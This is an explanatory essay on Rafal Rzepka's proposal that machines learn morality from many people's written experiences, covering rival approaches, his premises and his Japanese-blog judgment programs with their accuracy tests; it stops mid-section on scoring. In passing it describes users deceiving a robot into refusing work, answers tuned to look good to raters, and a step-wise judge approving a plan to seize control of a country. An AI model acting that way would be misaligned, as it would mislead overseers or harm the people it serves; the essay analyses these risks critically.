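# Rafal Rzepka's argument that AGI should learn morality from descriptions of human experience

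## The problem of teaching machines right from wrong, and the main answers to it

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines that can judge and choose actions on moral grounds. Rafal Rzepka, a language-processing researcher at Hokkaido University in Japan, has worked in it since 2005. He argues that a machine should base its sense of right and wrong on the written experiences of a great many ordinary people, rather than on rules written by a few experts. He has in mind both household robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the full range of tasks people can.

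The makers of a machine with a single job can list most of what may go wrong with it, but a robot that does whatever its owner asks will eventually meet a situation that nobody foresaw. This can happen even to a vacuum cleaner. In *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014), Rzepka and Kenji Araki, his colleague at Hokkaido and usual co-author, imagine someone calling "Baby is sleeping!" to a Roomba while it is cleaning. The words contain no command, so to respond well the robot has to work out that cleaning makes noise, that the noise comes from the robot and not the baby, that noise wakes babies, and that the user will be unhappy if this baby wakes.

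Ordinary speech can also mislead machines. In *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners That Could Also Teach You How to Be*, Rzepka and Araki (2015) describe a robot that calls the emergency services because its owner plans to "kill some time" at the weekend. Another robot steals a cup of coffee after hearing "grab me a cup of coffee". A third refuses to clean the kitchen because cleaning kills bacteria. These machines lack commonsense moral knowledge, which is what most people in a culture take for granted about which acts are good or bad and what usually follows from them. People begin to learn it in early childhood and seldom have to state it.

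Researchers have proposed several ways to teach machines right from wrong. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. They distinguish top-down designs, in which people program in moral knowledge they already have, from bottom-up designs, in which the machine learns from examples. Most of the 48 were top-down, a little under a quarter mixed the two, and about a tenth relied on learning techniques alone.

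### Rules and formal logic

The case for writing the rules by hand is that people can read them. An engineer, a regulator or a court can check what the machine will do before anyone switches it on, and can find the faulty rule if it later goes wrong. Designers can also justify a rule with an argument from moral philosophy rather than by how many people accept it.

Formal logic strengthens the case for explicit rules. Deontic logic has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition, so a programmer can write a moral code in it and let the machine derive what the code requires. A model checker, a program that exhaustively searches the states a system can reach, can then confirm that none of them breaks the specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe one such system, ETHAN, which Dennis and colleagues built for aircraft facing conflicting navigation regulations. ETHAN ranks four principles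 (do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, do not damage property) and picks the course of action that violates them least. A system that learns from examples offers no comparable guarantee, since it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it has seen.

Such a proof is persuasive for an aircraft under a written rulebook, but less so for a robot in a kitchen. A proof is only as good as its specification, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the method assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. Each exception makes a rule longer, and when rules conflict, somebody has to have decided in advance which one takes priority.

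Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics*, illustrated the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a fictional code whose first law forbids a robot to harm a human being. The laws sounded logical to them, but their robot would have had trouble with the verb "harm". Even if a programmer proved that a robot never does anything its program classes as harm, the proof would not establish whether waking the baby counts as harm. Nine years later, they used the computer scientist Donald Perlis's term "brittleness" for the general problem that programs break in situations the programmer did not provide for and that nobody can program all the rules.

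Some top-down designs replace the list of rules with a calculation. The Utilibot, a household robot that Cloos proposed in 2005, would choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. This removes conflicts between rules, but somebody still has to assign numerical values to things like a baby's sleep.

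### Cases judged by experts

Other researchers would have the machine learn from cases that competent people have already judged. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) argue for relying on ethicists because ethics takes much study and experience, and because AI researchers should show ethicists the respect they expect for their own expertise. Relying on experts could also help protect a machine from learning the majority's moral mistakes. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that until about 150 years ago, people in considerable parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. A machine that learned from the majority then would have learned this too, whereas trained ethicists at least have the habit of asking whether a common opinion can be defended.

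Three systems show the range of the approach. GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, uses inductive logic to find a general principle that fits specialists' verdicts on dilemmas. SIROCCO, by Bruce McLaren, retrieves the past cases and the provisions of a professional code most relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on descriptions of killing and allowing to die, each marked acceptable or unacceptable, and tested whether it could classify new ones.

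In 2015, Rzepka and Araki objected to these systems mostly on practical grounds. They thought that supervising GenEth would be laborious and costly, and that the number of circumstances that can change a verdict has no clear limit, which makes the task hard for both the supervisors and the learning program. SIROCCO works on a closed set of data but, unlike Guarini's network, it can explain its answers by citing the specialists' own explanations.

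A deeper difficulty is that ethicists disagree. The Andersons respond that a machine should not act on its own where there is no consensus about the right thing to do. This is prudent, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is itself a moral choice, and that it forgoes whatever good the machine could have done. Most of the questions that arise in a home, such as whether to vacuum near a cot, are also too small for any ethicist to have ruled on them.

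### Learning from behaviour and from ratings

In value learning, a machine infers from data what people value, instead of receiving the values as rules. The two best-known techniques use what people do and what they say they prefer.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning the programmer supplies a reward function R, which gives a number to each situation s, and the machine looks for a policy π, a way of choosing acts, that collects the most reward over time. The inverse problem takes a policy π\* that people are already following and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it:

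E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π\*] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π] for every other policy π

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. R must be chosen so that nobody could have scored higher on it than the people observed. A machine that has found R can pursue it in places where it never watched anyone. This is attractive because people's behavior reveals many things they would never think to tell a programmer.

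Many reward functions R satisfy the inequality, including one that is zero everywhere, so the programmer must add assumptions about which to prefer. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may value exercise or fear lifts. People also act against their own values out of haste or weakness, and an algorithm based on the assumption that they always choose well will treat these lapses as preferences.

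The other technique is to ask people directly, which is now a standard part of training language models. These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words, which lets them produce and judge text. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. Defenders can say that most people recognise a considerate answer far more easily than they can define one, and that ratings can cover topics no rulebook mentions. But raters reward answers that look good to them, which may not actually be good, and when a company hires the raters and writes their instructions, a fairly small group again makes the decisions.

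Tolmeijer and colleagues list three questions for any system that draws on popular morality: whose values count, how to obtain them, and how to combine them. Both value learning and Rzepka's approach have to answer all three. Rzepka has also treated inverse reinforcement learning as more than a competitor. His page at Hokkaido University lists a grant for 2017 to 2021 on acquiring contextual knowledge for large-scale inverse reinforcement learning, which suggests he saw text as a source of the circumstances that records of behaviour alone leave out.

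### Rzepka's answer and where he published it

Rzepka would have the machine search what large numbers of people have written about their actions and what happened afterwards. It would call an act good or bad when those experiences clearly support one judgment, and withhold judgment otherwise.

Rzepka came to this from the study of language. He took a master's degree in Japanese linguistics at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznan in 1999, with a thesis on how people communicate in Japanese online chat. In 2004 he took a doctorate in engineering at Hokkaido University, with a dissertation on retrieving commonsense and emotional knowledge from the internet. He is now an associate professor there and lead manager of the special interest group on AGI of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). With Matthew Ikle, Arthur Franz and Ben Goertzel, he edited the proceedings of the 2018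 AGI conference. In Hokkaido University's *Research Interests* he describes AGI as AI that should reason about the world on human terms, learn how to learn, and explain what it has learned. He has long connected his work with safety. In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup* (2009), he, Komuda and Araki present their research as a contribution to "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AI that stays beneficial to people.

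Most of the argument appeared in short papers at symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), at workshops of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and at JSAI meetings. Two papers reached the proceedings of the AGI conferences. In the earlier one, Rzepka and Araki (2017), in *What People Say*, describe their method as web-based casuistry; casuistry is the practice of judging a new case by comparing it with known cases rather than by deducing from a principle. The main papers, with dates and venues from the publication list at Hokkaido University, are these:

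- 2005: *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, Arlington
- 2014: *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, AAAI Spring Symposium, Stanford
- 2015: *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners That Could Also Teach You How to Be*, IJCAI workshop, Buenos Aires
- 2015: *Semantic Analysis of Bloggers Experiences as a Knowledge Source of Average Human Morality*, a chapter in the book *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology*
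- 2017: *What People Say?*, AGI conference, Melbourne
- 2018: *Importance of Contextual Knowledge in Artificial Moral Agents Development*, AAAI Spring Symposium, Stanford
- 2018: Rzepka, Li and Araki, *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition*, JSAI annual conference
- 2021: *Current Language Models Might Not Be Suitable For Reverse Engineering Moral Wisdom of Crowds*, workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's conference, Vienna
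- 2022: *Comparison of Zero-Shot Ethical Classification With and Without Automatically Generated Consequences*, AAAI Spring Symposium, online
- 2024: *Semantic Primes-Inspired Tacit Knowledge Dataset*, AGI conference, Seattle
- 2025: *Toward Safer World and Agent Modeling with Natural Semantic Metalanguage-based Controlled Cognition*, JSAI annual conference

The contents page of the symposium that included the 2005 paper also lists papers on rival approaches: Asimov's laws, top-down and bottom-up designs, and the Utilibot (AAAI, 2005).

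### Why the existing commonsense databases seemed too thin

Databases of common sense already existed when Rzepka began, and a machine could have used them instead of the web. The best known are Cyc and ConceptNet. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, and its staff write everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic. ConceptNet is a network of concepts that grew out of sentences volunteers contributed to a project called Open Mind Common Sense. Like hand-coded rules, both have the advantage that each entry comes from a person and anyone can look it up.

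Rzepka and Araki thought common sense was too fluid and too broad for this treatment. Even a crowd of volunteers asked to type in what everybody knows will not think of most of it. As evidence, they counted the entries about restaurants in ConceptNet in 2015. The English version, the largest, had 90, and the Japanese version had none. A count for one word is weak evidence about a whole database, but "restaurant" was a good choice because eating at one has been a stock example of everyday knowledge since the 1970s. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used it then to explain "scripts", the familiar sequences of events that let people know what comes next. The script also varies with the place, so a robot that knew only the classic version would wait for a waiter at McDonald's.

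Rzepka, Krawczyk and Araki (2015) extend the complaint to databases that programs fill automatically in a companion paper, *Replacing Sensors with Text Occurrences for Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*. They queried NELL, a system that gathers facts from web pages. It identified a "red car" as a vehicle, but it had only a weak link between "red carpet" and the word "model", and no entry for "red face". A robot needs to know that ashamed people blush to notice that it has embarrassed a guest. Automatic gathering had some advantage, since NELL and two similar collections included the physical properties of a pizza, while Cyc and ConceptNet did not. But much of what the automatic systems collected was encyclopedic fact, with little about physical, social or emotional life.

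The three wanted concrete examples of situations, with different people, objects and places, that a program could compare with one another. They objected to relying on people to think of database entries and type them in, when bloggers were already describing such situations every day. They did not object to databases themselves, and in 2014 and 2015 Rzepka held a small grant for generating Japanese ConceptNet entries automatically.

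## Rzepka's case for learning from the experience of many people

Rzepka and Araki made their case for learning from the crowd piecemeal, in their papers of 2005, 2014 and 2015. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules cannot cover everyday life, and a robot cannot apply even a simple one, such as Asimov's ban on harming people, without knowing what counts as harm.
2. Most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they speak without studying grammar.
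3. People write down acts, motives, feelings and punishments in great numbers.
4. Pooled, these records show how the average person judges an act.
5. The majority is usually right when it judges other people's behaviour.
6. Therefore, a machine that acts only where a clear majority agrees is safer than one that obeys rules from a few authors.

The idea grew out of a chatbot. To avoid writing its personality by hand, Rzepka and Araki had tried to calculate the average Japanese internet user, a "Mr. Internet" who wore jeans and liked beer because most users did. A whole personality proved too hard to calculate, but they kept the statistical method and in 2005 proposed it as a "safety valve" for household robots. They asked whether machines would be safer "imitating millions not few", but thought it was too early to answer.

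Ten years later, in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, Rzepka and Araki (2015) were confident enough to give their machine a single rule, "always try to increase user's well-being but never violate common sense". The second half of the rule limits what owners can have the machine do. The futurist Michio Kaku had argued that nobody could program robots to avoid conflicts, since the robots would be extensions of owners with different views of the world. Rzepka and Araki agreed that buyers will want to shape a robot's personality, but thought it dangerous to leave all the responsibility with the buyer. Unlike a kitchen knife, a robot that takes orders in ordinary speech can commit a theft its owner never intended.

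### Bentham, Kohlberg and Haidt

Rzepka and Araki took from Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, the assumption that people always act to feel good. In one of their examples from 2005, an owner tells his robot he is cold. The robot works out whether being cold is bad for him, finds out what people usually do about it, and offers to do whichever of those things it can. Bentham also held that a pleasure or pain counts for more the longer it lasts and the more people it affects. By 2014, Rzepka and Araki were adding measures of both.

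Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, described moral development as a series of stages. A child thinks first of punishment, then of reward, and only later of other people's approval and the law. Rzepka and Araki turned this into a list of social consequences to search for, among them scolding, praise, punishment and forgiveness. Such consequences can mislead a machine about which acts are wrong. In *Machine Moral Development*, which Rzepka co-wrote, Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010) point out that assassins are paid for killing. They also imagine parents who ground a child for a day for killing a hamster and for a week for eating sweets before dinner. The child will conclude that eating the sweets was worse. Komuda and colleagues therefore wanted the machine to consider motives and intentions as well.

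The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave Rzepka and Araki a reason to prefer cases to principles. He argued that people judge by quick, unconscious feelings and find their reasons afterwards. If he is right, a programmer who asks people for their principles will mostly collect rationalisations, and would do better to reverse-engineer their judgments from thousands of cases. Haidt developed this theory in opposition to Kohlberg, who believed that moral growth consists of better reasoning. Rzepka and Araki can use both because they take little more than a checklist from Kohlberg. Kohlberg's theory does not support trusting the crowd, since he thought that most adults never reach the highest stages of moral development.

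### Rules and the comparison with grammar

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. In *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment*, Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) argue that this seems to cover everything only until someone asks how the robot will predict the harm. A machine that learns from the crowd must make the same predictions, but it can consult stories in which the writer tells what happened next. The three researchers concede that a machine with one task may need no moral knowledge. For a self-driving car, they think "avoid collisions" is enough and adding "because it may harm a human being" gains nothing. That rule is not enough even for cars, which may have to choose between two collisions, but the concession does mean that the premise that machines need moral knowledge applies only to machines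 with many tasks.

The makers of Rzepka's machine still have to choose its single rule, the size of the majority, and the words that count as signs of good or bad. In 2015, Rzepka and Araki called this human contribution tiny, at 258 keywords in two categories. This takes much less work than writing a code of conduct, but a word in the wrong category would distort every verdict that relied on it.

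The comparison with grammar makes it plausible that a machine could learn moral competence from examples. Rzepka and Araki observed in 2005 that most people never seriously think of stealing for pleasure or killing to calm their anger, and would find it hard to say why. But in a language, common usage determines what is correct. If all English speakers began to say "goed", it would be good English. Morality differs, since widespread approval did not make slavery right. The comparison is therefore a reason to think that a machine could learn its community's morality, but not that this morality is sound.

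### What people write down, and what text leaves out

People tend to write about what strikes them, so written records overstate the unusual. Rzepka and Araki complained in 2014 that the news media's hunt for sensational stories skews people's picture of other countries, and blogs can have the same fault. The web is also full of fiction, including games in which killing is enjoyable. In 2015 they replied that even people who invent worlds give them human emotions and punish the evil deeds in them, so a machine can learn what people care about from a story about dragons. This is a reasonable answer for stories with a moral, but it does little for games, where the program would have to recognise that it is reading about play.

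A record also has to include enough of the circumstances. Rzepka and Araki give the example of selling one's body, which people judge differently if a woman does it to feed her children than if she does it to become a Hollywood star. They expected to find such reasons in the blogs. A later project suggests that this expectation was optimistic. In that project, on inverse reinforcement learning, Rzepka aimed to build text data that could stand in for a human teacher. *Development of a System for Collecting Context Data* (Rzepka, 2022) reports that a method for automatically filling in missing events produced unnatural results. The project instead created 21,592 sentences for recognising how changes of context matter, and 8,800 five-sentence stories.

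Critics of purely symbolic AI have long argued that a machine cannot understand the world without sensing and acting in it. Rzepka and Araki replied in 2014 that a machine can learn from other people's experience, just as people get much of their own from conversation, television and books. For example, a blind person can reason about red lights, and a deaf person knows that loud noise causes trouble. Some researchers see mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act, as a basis of empathy. Rzepka and Araki hoped that average emotional reactions collected from the web might play the same role in a machine. They acknowledged that the mirror neuron theory has critics and that their own substitute was unproven.

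The blind person is a weaker example than it looks, because she has a body and four other senses to help her understand what people tell her. Even if a machine can learn from other people's experience that noise wakes babies, it cannot learn from that experience whether there is a baby in the room. Rzepka and Araki recognized in 2015 that a robot without good vision might believe a malicious person who said that the baby in the cradle was an old doll to be thrown away. They still wanted future sensors to describe their signals in ordinary language, because people could then inspect the robot's reasoning and ask it to explain itself. Rzepka has since worked on machine vision too. In *SafeSight* (2026), Binghao Wang and Rzepka examine the false alarms that robots raise when they use models trained on images and text to spot hazards in the home.

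### Whether the majority is right

Pooling judgments helps only if people agree to some extent. Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues asked men aged 20 to 35 about twelve situations, such as stealing a car, killing a sick dog and accidentally killing a man. The respondents agreed completely on about 11% of the answers, and agreement reached 75% on a little over 30% of them. Komuda and colleagues called this promising, but it suggests that clear majorities may be less common than Rzepka's argument requires.

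Rzepka proposes that the machine act only when more than two-thirds of people agree. When they don't, it does nothing, which is safe unless inaction is itself dangerous. In 2005, Rzepka and Araki imagined an intruder entering while the robot's owner is out. They asked whether the robot would be any use if most people would be too frightened to act and it did the same. They expected their robot to call the emergency services. They also asked, without answering, whether anyone could sue the owner or programmer if the robot hurt the intruder, given that most of society had decided what it should do.

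A clear majority can also be wrong. At first Rzepka and Araki assumed that the majority is always correct, and said they would keep the assumption for as long as it worked. They admitted that most people are wrong about some things, such as the exact height of Mount Everest, which satellites have remeasured, but thought such errors harmless because they do not affect daily life. Moral errors, unlike errors about Everest, do affect daily life. If most parents believe that beating children is good for them, many children suffer.

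By 2014 they had narrowed their claim to say that most people are right when they judge others, even if they are wrong about why. This is a better assumption, since someone who judges a stranger usually has nothing to gain from the verdict. But relying on it does not protect people against whom a whole community is prejudiced. Komuda and colleagues mention lynching as a case where social approval and the law conflict.

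Rzepka and Araki thought that anonymity made Japanese bloggers frank, but said it was hard to claim that the bloggers' average opinion represents everyone's. They also knew from James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* that groups do badly when their members work together or follow a charismatic leader. In *Global Brain That Makes You Think Twice*, Rzepka, Mazur and colleagues (2016) add that a crowd needs diversity and decentralisation, and that common sense is often wrong. They give the example of outdated "facts" that foreigners repeat about Japan.

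To correct the crowd, Rzepka and Araki planned a "doubt mechanism" that would compare its opinion with scientific papers, legal documents and blogs in other languages. Each could catch some errors:

- **Science** can correct a factual mistake behind a moral judgment, for example about whether a punishment works. It cannot measure whether a lie is wrong. Rzepka, Mazur and colleagues also remark that studies contradict each other every year about whether coffee and red wine are healthy.
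- **Law** records judgments that people have argued over at length, but laws once protected slavery. Rzepka and colleagues wanted to use court data as a check while also citing Daniel Kahneman's report that judges' verdicts change with how hungry they are.
- **Other languages** can reveal that a belief is merely local. However, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) compares German, Czech, Arabic, Chinese and English and finds that the moral differences inside multilingual models need not match differences in what people in those countries think. Blog searches work differently, but there too a disagreement between languages might come from the texts or the tools.

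The checks also bring back the problem that learning from many people was supposed to solve, because one of a few designers has to decide in advance whether the bloggers or the law prevails when they disagree.

Even a perfectly representative crowd would show only what people approve of, which may not be what is right. Komuda, Rzepka and Araki distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people consider right, from normative ethics, the study of what they should consider right. They side with the descriptive approach because they think moral theory contributes almost nothing to machine ethics until an engineer can use it. They borrow Aristotle's definition of "good" as "what everybody desires", but this doesn't answer the objection, since people can desire bad things. Rzepka's modest aim of 2005 gives him a stronger defence. A safety valve only has to stop a household robot from doing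 things that nearly everyone would condemn, which doesn't require finding the moral truth. A record of what people condemn is good evidence of what those things are.

### Users who lie to the robot

A robot that learns from conversation can be misled by the people it talks to. A mischievous user could teach it that seeing what is on somebody's mind requires opening the skull with a can opener. In 2014, Rzepka and Araki imagined users who call dust "people" and tell a vacuum cleaner that it is killing people by cleaning. The robot might conclude that it is a bad agent and should not operate. If a child persuaded the robot that it was a tank, it might refuse to clean.

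Their remedy is a hardcoded core, a small set of facts in plain language that no user can change. The core would specify that the robot is a Roomba, which commands mean "stop" and "run", and that operating with its rotor on is called "cleaning". The robot would also need a built-in way to calculate the difference between good and bad, and would learn the rest from the outside knowledge of millions of people. They thought new laws would probably have to make manufacturers define these functions properly.

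This protects the robot's knowledge of itself better than its knowledge of its surroundings. A Roomba that knows it is cleaning can look up that cleaning does not kill people, but it cannot look up whether the thing in the cradle is a doll. The core also cannot stop someone from publishing thousands of false stories for the program to count.

Rzepka and Araki also noted that a robot able to lie could save someone from a murderer by lying about where that person is, but could also lie to the police for a criminal owner. They asked whether a machine that can lie should count as safe, but did not answer the question.

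### Average, yet better than average

Rzepka and Araki want the machine to reproduce the moral intuitions of the average person. They also say that it could make morally better decisions than the average person and warn its owner when he is being unfair. Their reasons are that it can consult millions of experiences, has no urge to avoid inconvenient viewpoints, and uses feelings only as its maker allows. Similarly, according to The Outline's *Artificial intelligence*, researchers at Duke University wrote that a system pooling many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual.

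A simple statistical model shows how far the two aims are compatible. Suppose that an act has a correct moral score t, and that person i gives it the score xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ. Here b is a bias that everyone shares, and eᵢ is that person's own error, which is zero on average and has variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error is:

- for one person: b² + σ²
- for the average of n people: b² + σ²/n

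With a thousand people, the personal errors almost vanish. The pooled judgment can therefore be better than that of a typical member of the crowd, so it is consistent to want a machine that is both average and better than average. But the shared error, b², remains however many people write blogs. Most people share the biases that Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented, which are the errors Rzepka and Araki most want to correct. When bloggers copy each other's opinions, their errors are no longer independent, so averaging removes less of the error.

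Rzepka and Araki partly recognised this in 2014. They held that crowd experience is enough for household robots, phones and cars, but that a machine meant to judge better than people would need to check popular beliefs against trustworthy sources. The claim that a machine could judge better than people therefore depends on this doubt mechanism, which they still described as future work in 2015.

### Ruling the world and cutting a finger

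In 2005, Rzepka and Araki found about 40.9 times more information on the web about what to do when you cut your finger than about what to do when you rule the world. They saw this as a safeguard, because a program could use a threshold to ignore possibilities that hardly anyone writes about, and so would deal with kitchen problems rather than world problems.

This is sensible for a kitchen robot but much less reassuring for an AGI, which might have to make choices that nobody has ever faced or written about. A shortage of text would protect people only if the machine noticed that it had no precedent and stopped. A program that judged actions one by one could approve every step of a plan to gain control of a country, because the steps could be things like borrowing money, hiring staff and making friends with officials, each of which has plenty of approving precedents.

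Rzepka and Araki expected robots to deal with new situations by analogy. Like children, the robots would first learn in a closed environment and show that they could handle small accidents. But the better a machine is at analogies, the less a shortage of text limits it, since it can reason from something as small as a cut finger to something as large as ruling the world. Rzepka and Araki asked whether people want machines to make decisions merely because they can draw analogies, but gave no firm answer. Rzepka nevertheless later made larger claims for the approach. In the title of a 2018 talk in Nagoya, Rzepka asked whether shared experiences are the only solution for safe artificial intelligence.

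### Other languages and tolerance

*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change* (2024), a study of Japanese language models, points out that common sense also depends on where the crowd lives. For this reason, Rzepka and Araki worked in Japanese at first. In an earlier study with Yali Ge, they had found that behaviour obvious to Chinese people, such as washing one's face after watching television, can be very rare among Japanese people.

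People also differ on more serious matters than face-washing. Rzepka and Araki noted in 2014 that Osama bin Laden was a hero to some groups, while others wanted him dead. Komuda and colleagues thought that every major religion and philosophy contains "do not kill", though for different reasons, but that values differ even between neighbourhoods. People who share a prohibition may still disagree about whom it protects and when it stops applying.

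At the JSAI annual conference in June 2018, Rzepka and colleagues discussed whether they could find universal ethical rules for an AGI to use. They extended their program, previously limited to Japanese, and ran preliminary tests in English and Chinese. In their design, the evidence for a universal rule is agreement between languages. This is better evidence than agreement within one country, although three large languages are a small sample of the world's cultures. They thought a machine with human-level intelligence should most likely adopt values such as tolerance, and ended by inviting Japanese AGI researchers to discuss such values.

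Tolerance would fill a gap in the method. In a country where few people fast for religious reasons, a robot that followed the majority might try to protect a fasting owner's well-being by repeatedly urging him to eat. A tolerant robot would let him fast. But tolerance concerns how to treat minorities, and counting majority opinion will not reliably produce it. If the majority were intolerant, designers would have to overrule it. They would also have to decide where tolerance ends, for instance when a community approves of hurting its own members.

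## How the programs judged an act, and how well they did

Rzepka and his colleagues wrote a series of programs based on the argument. Each one finds sentences in which people mention an act and counts the good and bad things described in them. None contains a rule about any particular act. All the scores below come from Japanese text, since trials in English and Chinese began only in 2018.

### The 2005 design

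The first design was part of GENTA (GENeral belief reTrieving Agent), the chatbot project that had produced "Mr. Internet". When GENTA lacked a piece of everyday knowledge, a crawler called Bacterium Lingualis would search Japanese web pages for opinions, habits and consequences.

Rzepka and Araki wanted the crawler to measure two things. The first, "Usualness", is how often a combination of words occurs on the web. If nobody has written about something, GENTA treats it as abnormal. This could help a robot notice something out of place, but it does not distinguish wrong acts from rare ones. Theft is common, and washing one's face after watching television is harmless even if hardly anyone does it.

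The second measure, "Positiveness", was meant to tell good from bad:

Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

Each word stands for the number of times people use it about the thing, and the factor of 1.3 gives extra weight to the stronger feelings. Suppose the crawler finds 20 statements that people dislike cold beer, 10 that they hate it, 60 that they like it and 20 that they love it (these numbers are invented). The result is (20 + 13) / (60 + 26) = 33/86, or 0.38. For warm beer, which most Japanese writers dislike, the result would be above 1. As printed, a higher "Positiveness" means people dislike the thing more. Elsewhere in the paper a low value is the warning sign, so Rzepka and Araki probably printed the fraction upside down.

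An opinion about a single thing is not enough to judge an act, so GENTA was also meant to collect scripts in Schank and Abelson's sense. Escaping, for instance, is neutral by itself but becomes negative as part of a robbery. If the crawler could not find a whole script, it would build one from individual causes and effects, which it could recognise by the Japanese forms for "if". It would also look for exceptions. For example, most people enjoy sweets, but the mother of a small child may think mainly of the child's teeth.

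Rzepka and Araki planned to test this on a simulated robot living with one person in a small virtual flat. The robot would have information about the furniture and its own simple movements, and would have to deal with fires and intruders while its owner was out. In the easier tests they later published, they gave a program a short phrase and compared its verdict with people's opinions.

### From the whole web to an archive of blogs

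*The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances* (Rzepka, Masui and Araki, 2009) describes an intermediate version that broke a sentence into an actor, an object and an action. The program used Google to find out what kind of thing the actor was. It classified the actor as human if enough pages said that the actor "has lied", and as an animal if enough pages mentioned keeping one. This worked for 90% of animals but only 60% of humans. The program then searched for what followed the act and counted expressions such as "not allowed" and words for emotions. The paper gives no scores for the program's moral verdicts.

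The first scores come from Rzepka and Araki's *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (2012). By then the program used two lexicons, or lists of words sorted into categories. One came from Akira Nakamura's dictionary of emotional expressions in Japanese literature, whose ten categories include joy, anger, fear and shame. The other was the Kohlberg-inspired list of social consequences, which had 134 expressions.

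The program first searched the web through Yahoo and reached a verdict on 72% of the acts, but only 55.1% of its verdicts matched those of human raters. It was also too slow for conversation. Rzepka and Araki therefore switched to an archive of Japanese blogs and searched for the stems of verbs. The program then reached verdicts on far fewer acts, but its accuracy rose to 77% with the emotional lexicon and 70.3% with the social one.

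The 77% accuracy depended on shrinking the lexicon. Nakamura's dictionary has 1,677 expressions, many of them archaic, and Rzepka and Araki kept only the 145 most frequent. They had good reasons for the cut, but with the full dictionary and the same blog text, accuracy was 40.7%.

### How the 2015 program reached a verdict

The program that Rzepka and Araki presented in 2015 takes a short Japanese phrase, such as the equivalent of "to steal a car", and works as follows:

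1. A parser splits the phrase into a noun, a particle (the small word that marks the noun's role) and a verb.
2. The program puts the verb into 15 forms that express "if" or "when", including past ones, and so makes 15 queries.
3. It looks for exact matches in a blog archive of 5.5 billion words and takes up to 100 snippets for each query.
4. It cleans the snippets. Japanese bloggers often end a sentence with an emoticon, so it replaces emoticons with full stops. It discards sentences that are very short, very long or contain explanations in brackets.
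5. A second parser divides each sentence into meaningful chunks, and the program looks in them for its 258 keywords, which come from the emotional and social lexicons.
6. It adds up the positive and negative matches, and the share of positive ones decides the verdict.

The program counts a keyword only if it comes after the verb. Otherwise a sentence about a man who was unhappy for years until he married a nice girl would count against marrying nice girls. The program also ignores a sentence if the chunk with the keyword contains a negation. This is cautious, but it discards evidence, such as a sentence saying that nobody was punished. Identical sentences from one blog entry count only once.

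The program divides the number of positive matches by the total number of positive and negative matches, then compares the result with two thresholds. In the original setting, it labels an act bad below 33.3% and good above 66.6%. In between, it labels the act ambiguous and gives no verdict. For example, if it finds 19 positive and 31 negative matches, the positive share is 38%, so the act is ambiguous. With thresholds of 40% and 60%, the same matches would make the act bad.

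The verdict therefore depends on how often good and bad words occur, and hardly at all on how good or bad the consequences are. One blogger's arrest and another's mild embarrassment each add one to N. Bentham's measures were supposed to correct this. *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus* describes a module that adds half a point for a word like "very" and subtracts half a point for "a bit", and another that converts expressions of time into days, so that "from morning till evening" becomes 0.4582. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki were still working on adding such measures to the program that judged acts.

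### The tests of 2012 and 2015

To get human verdicts, Rzepka and Araki asked seven Japanese students, six of them men, to rate acts from -5 (most immoral) to +5 (most moral). The acts included killing a cow, eating a hamburger, driving after drinking and having an abortion. Most came from applied ethics textbooks, with some everyday ones mixed in. The number of acts is 72 in the 2012 paper and 68 in the later ones. An act counted as bad if its average rating was below -2.5, good if it was above +2.5, and ambiguous otherwise.

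The students' ratings measured something slightly different from the program's verdict. If all seven students rated an act -2, they would agree that it was somewhat wrong, yet the act would count as ambiguous. The program would call it bad if most of the keywords it found were negative, which would lower its score. The students also understood the task differently from one another. Some rated driving a car as good because it is useful or pleasant, while others thought of accidents.

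The program earned one point when its verdict matched the students'. If one side said "ambiguous" and the other "good" or "bad", it usually got half a point. It got nothing for what Rzepka calls an explicit error, a verdict opposite to the human one. Explicit errors matter most for safety because a robot that mistakes a bad act for a good one may carry it out, while a robot that judges the act ambiguous can leave it alone.

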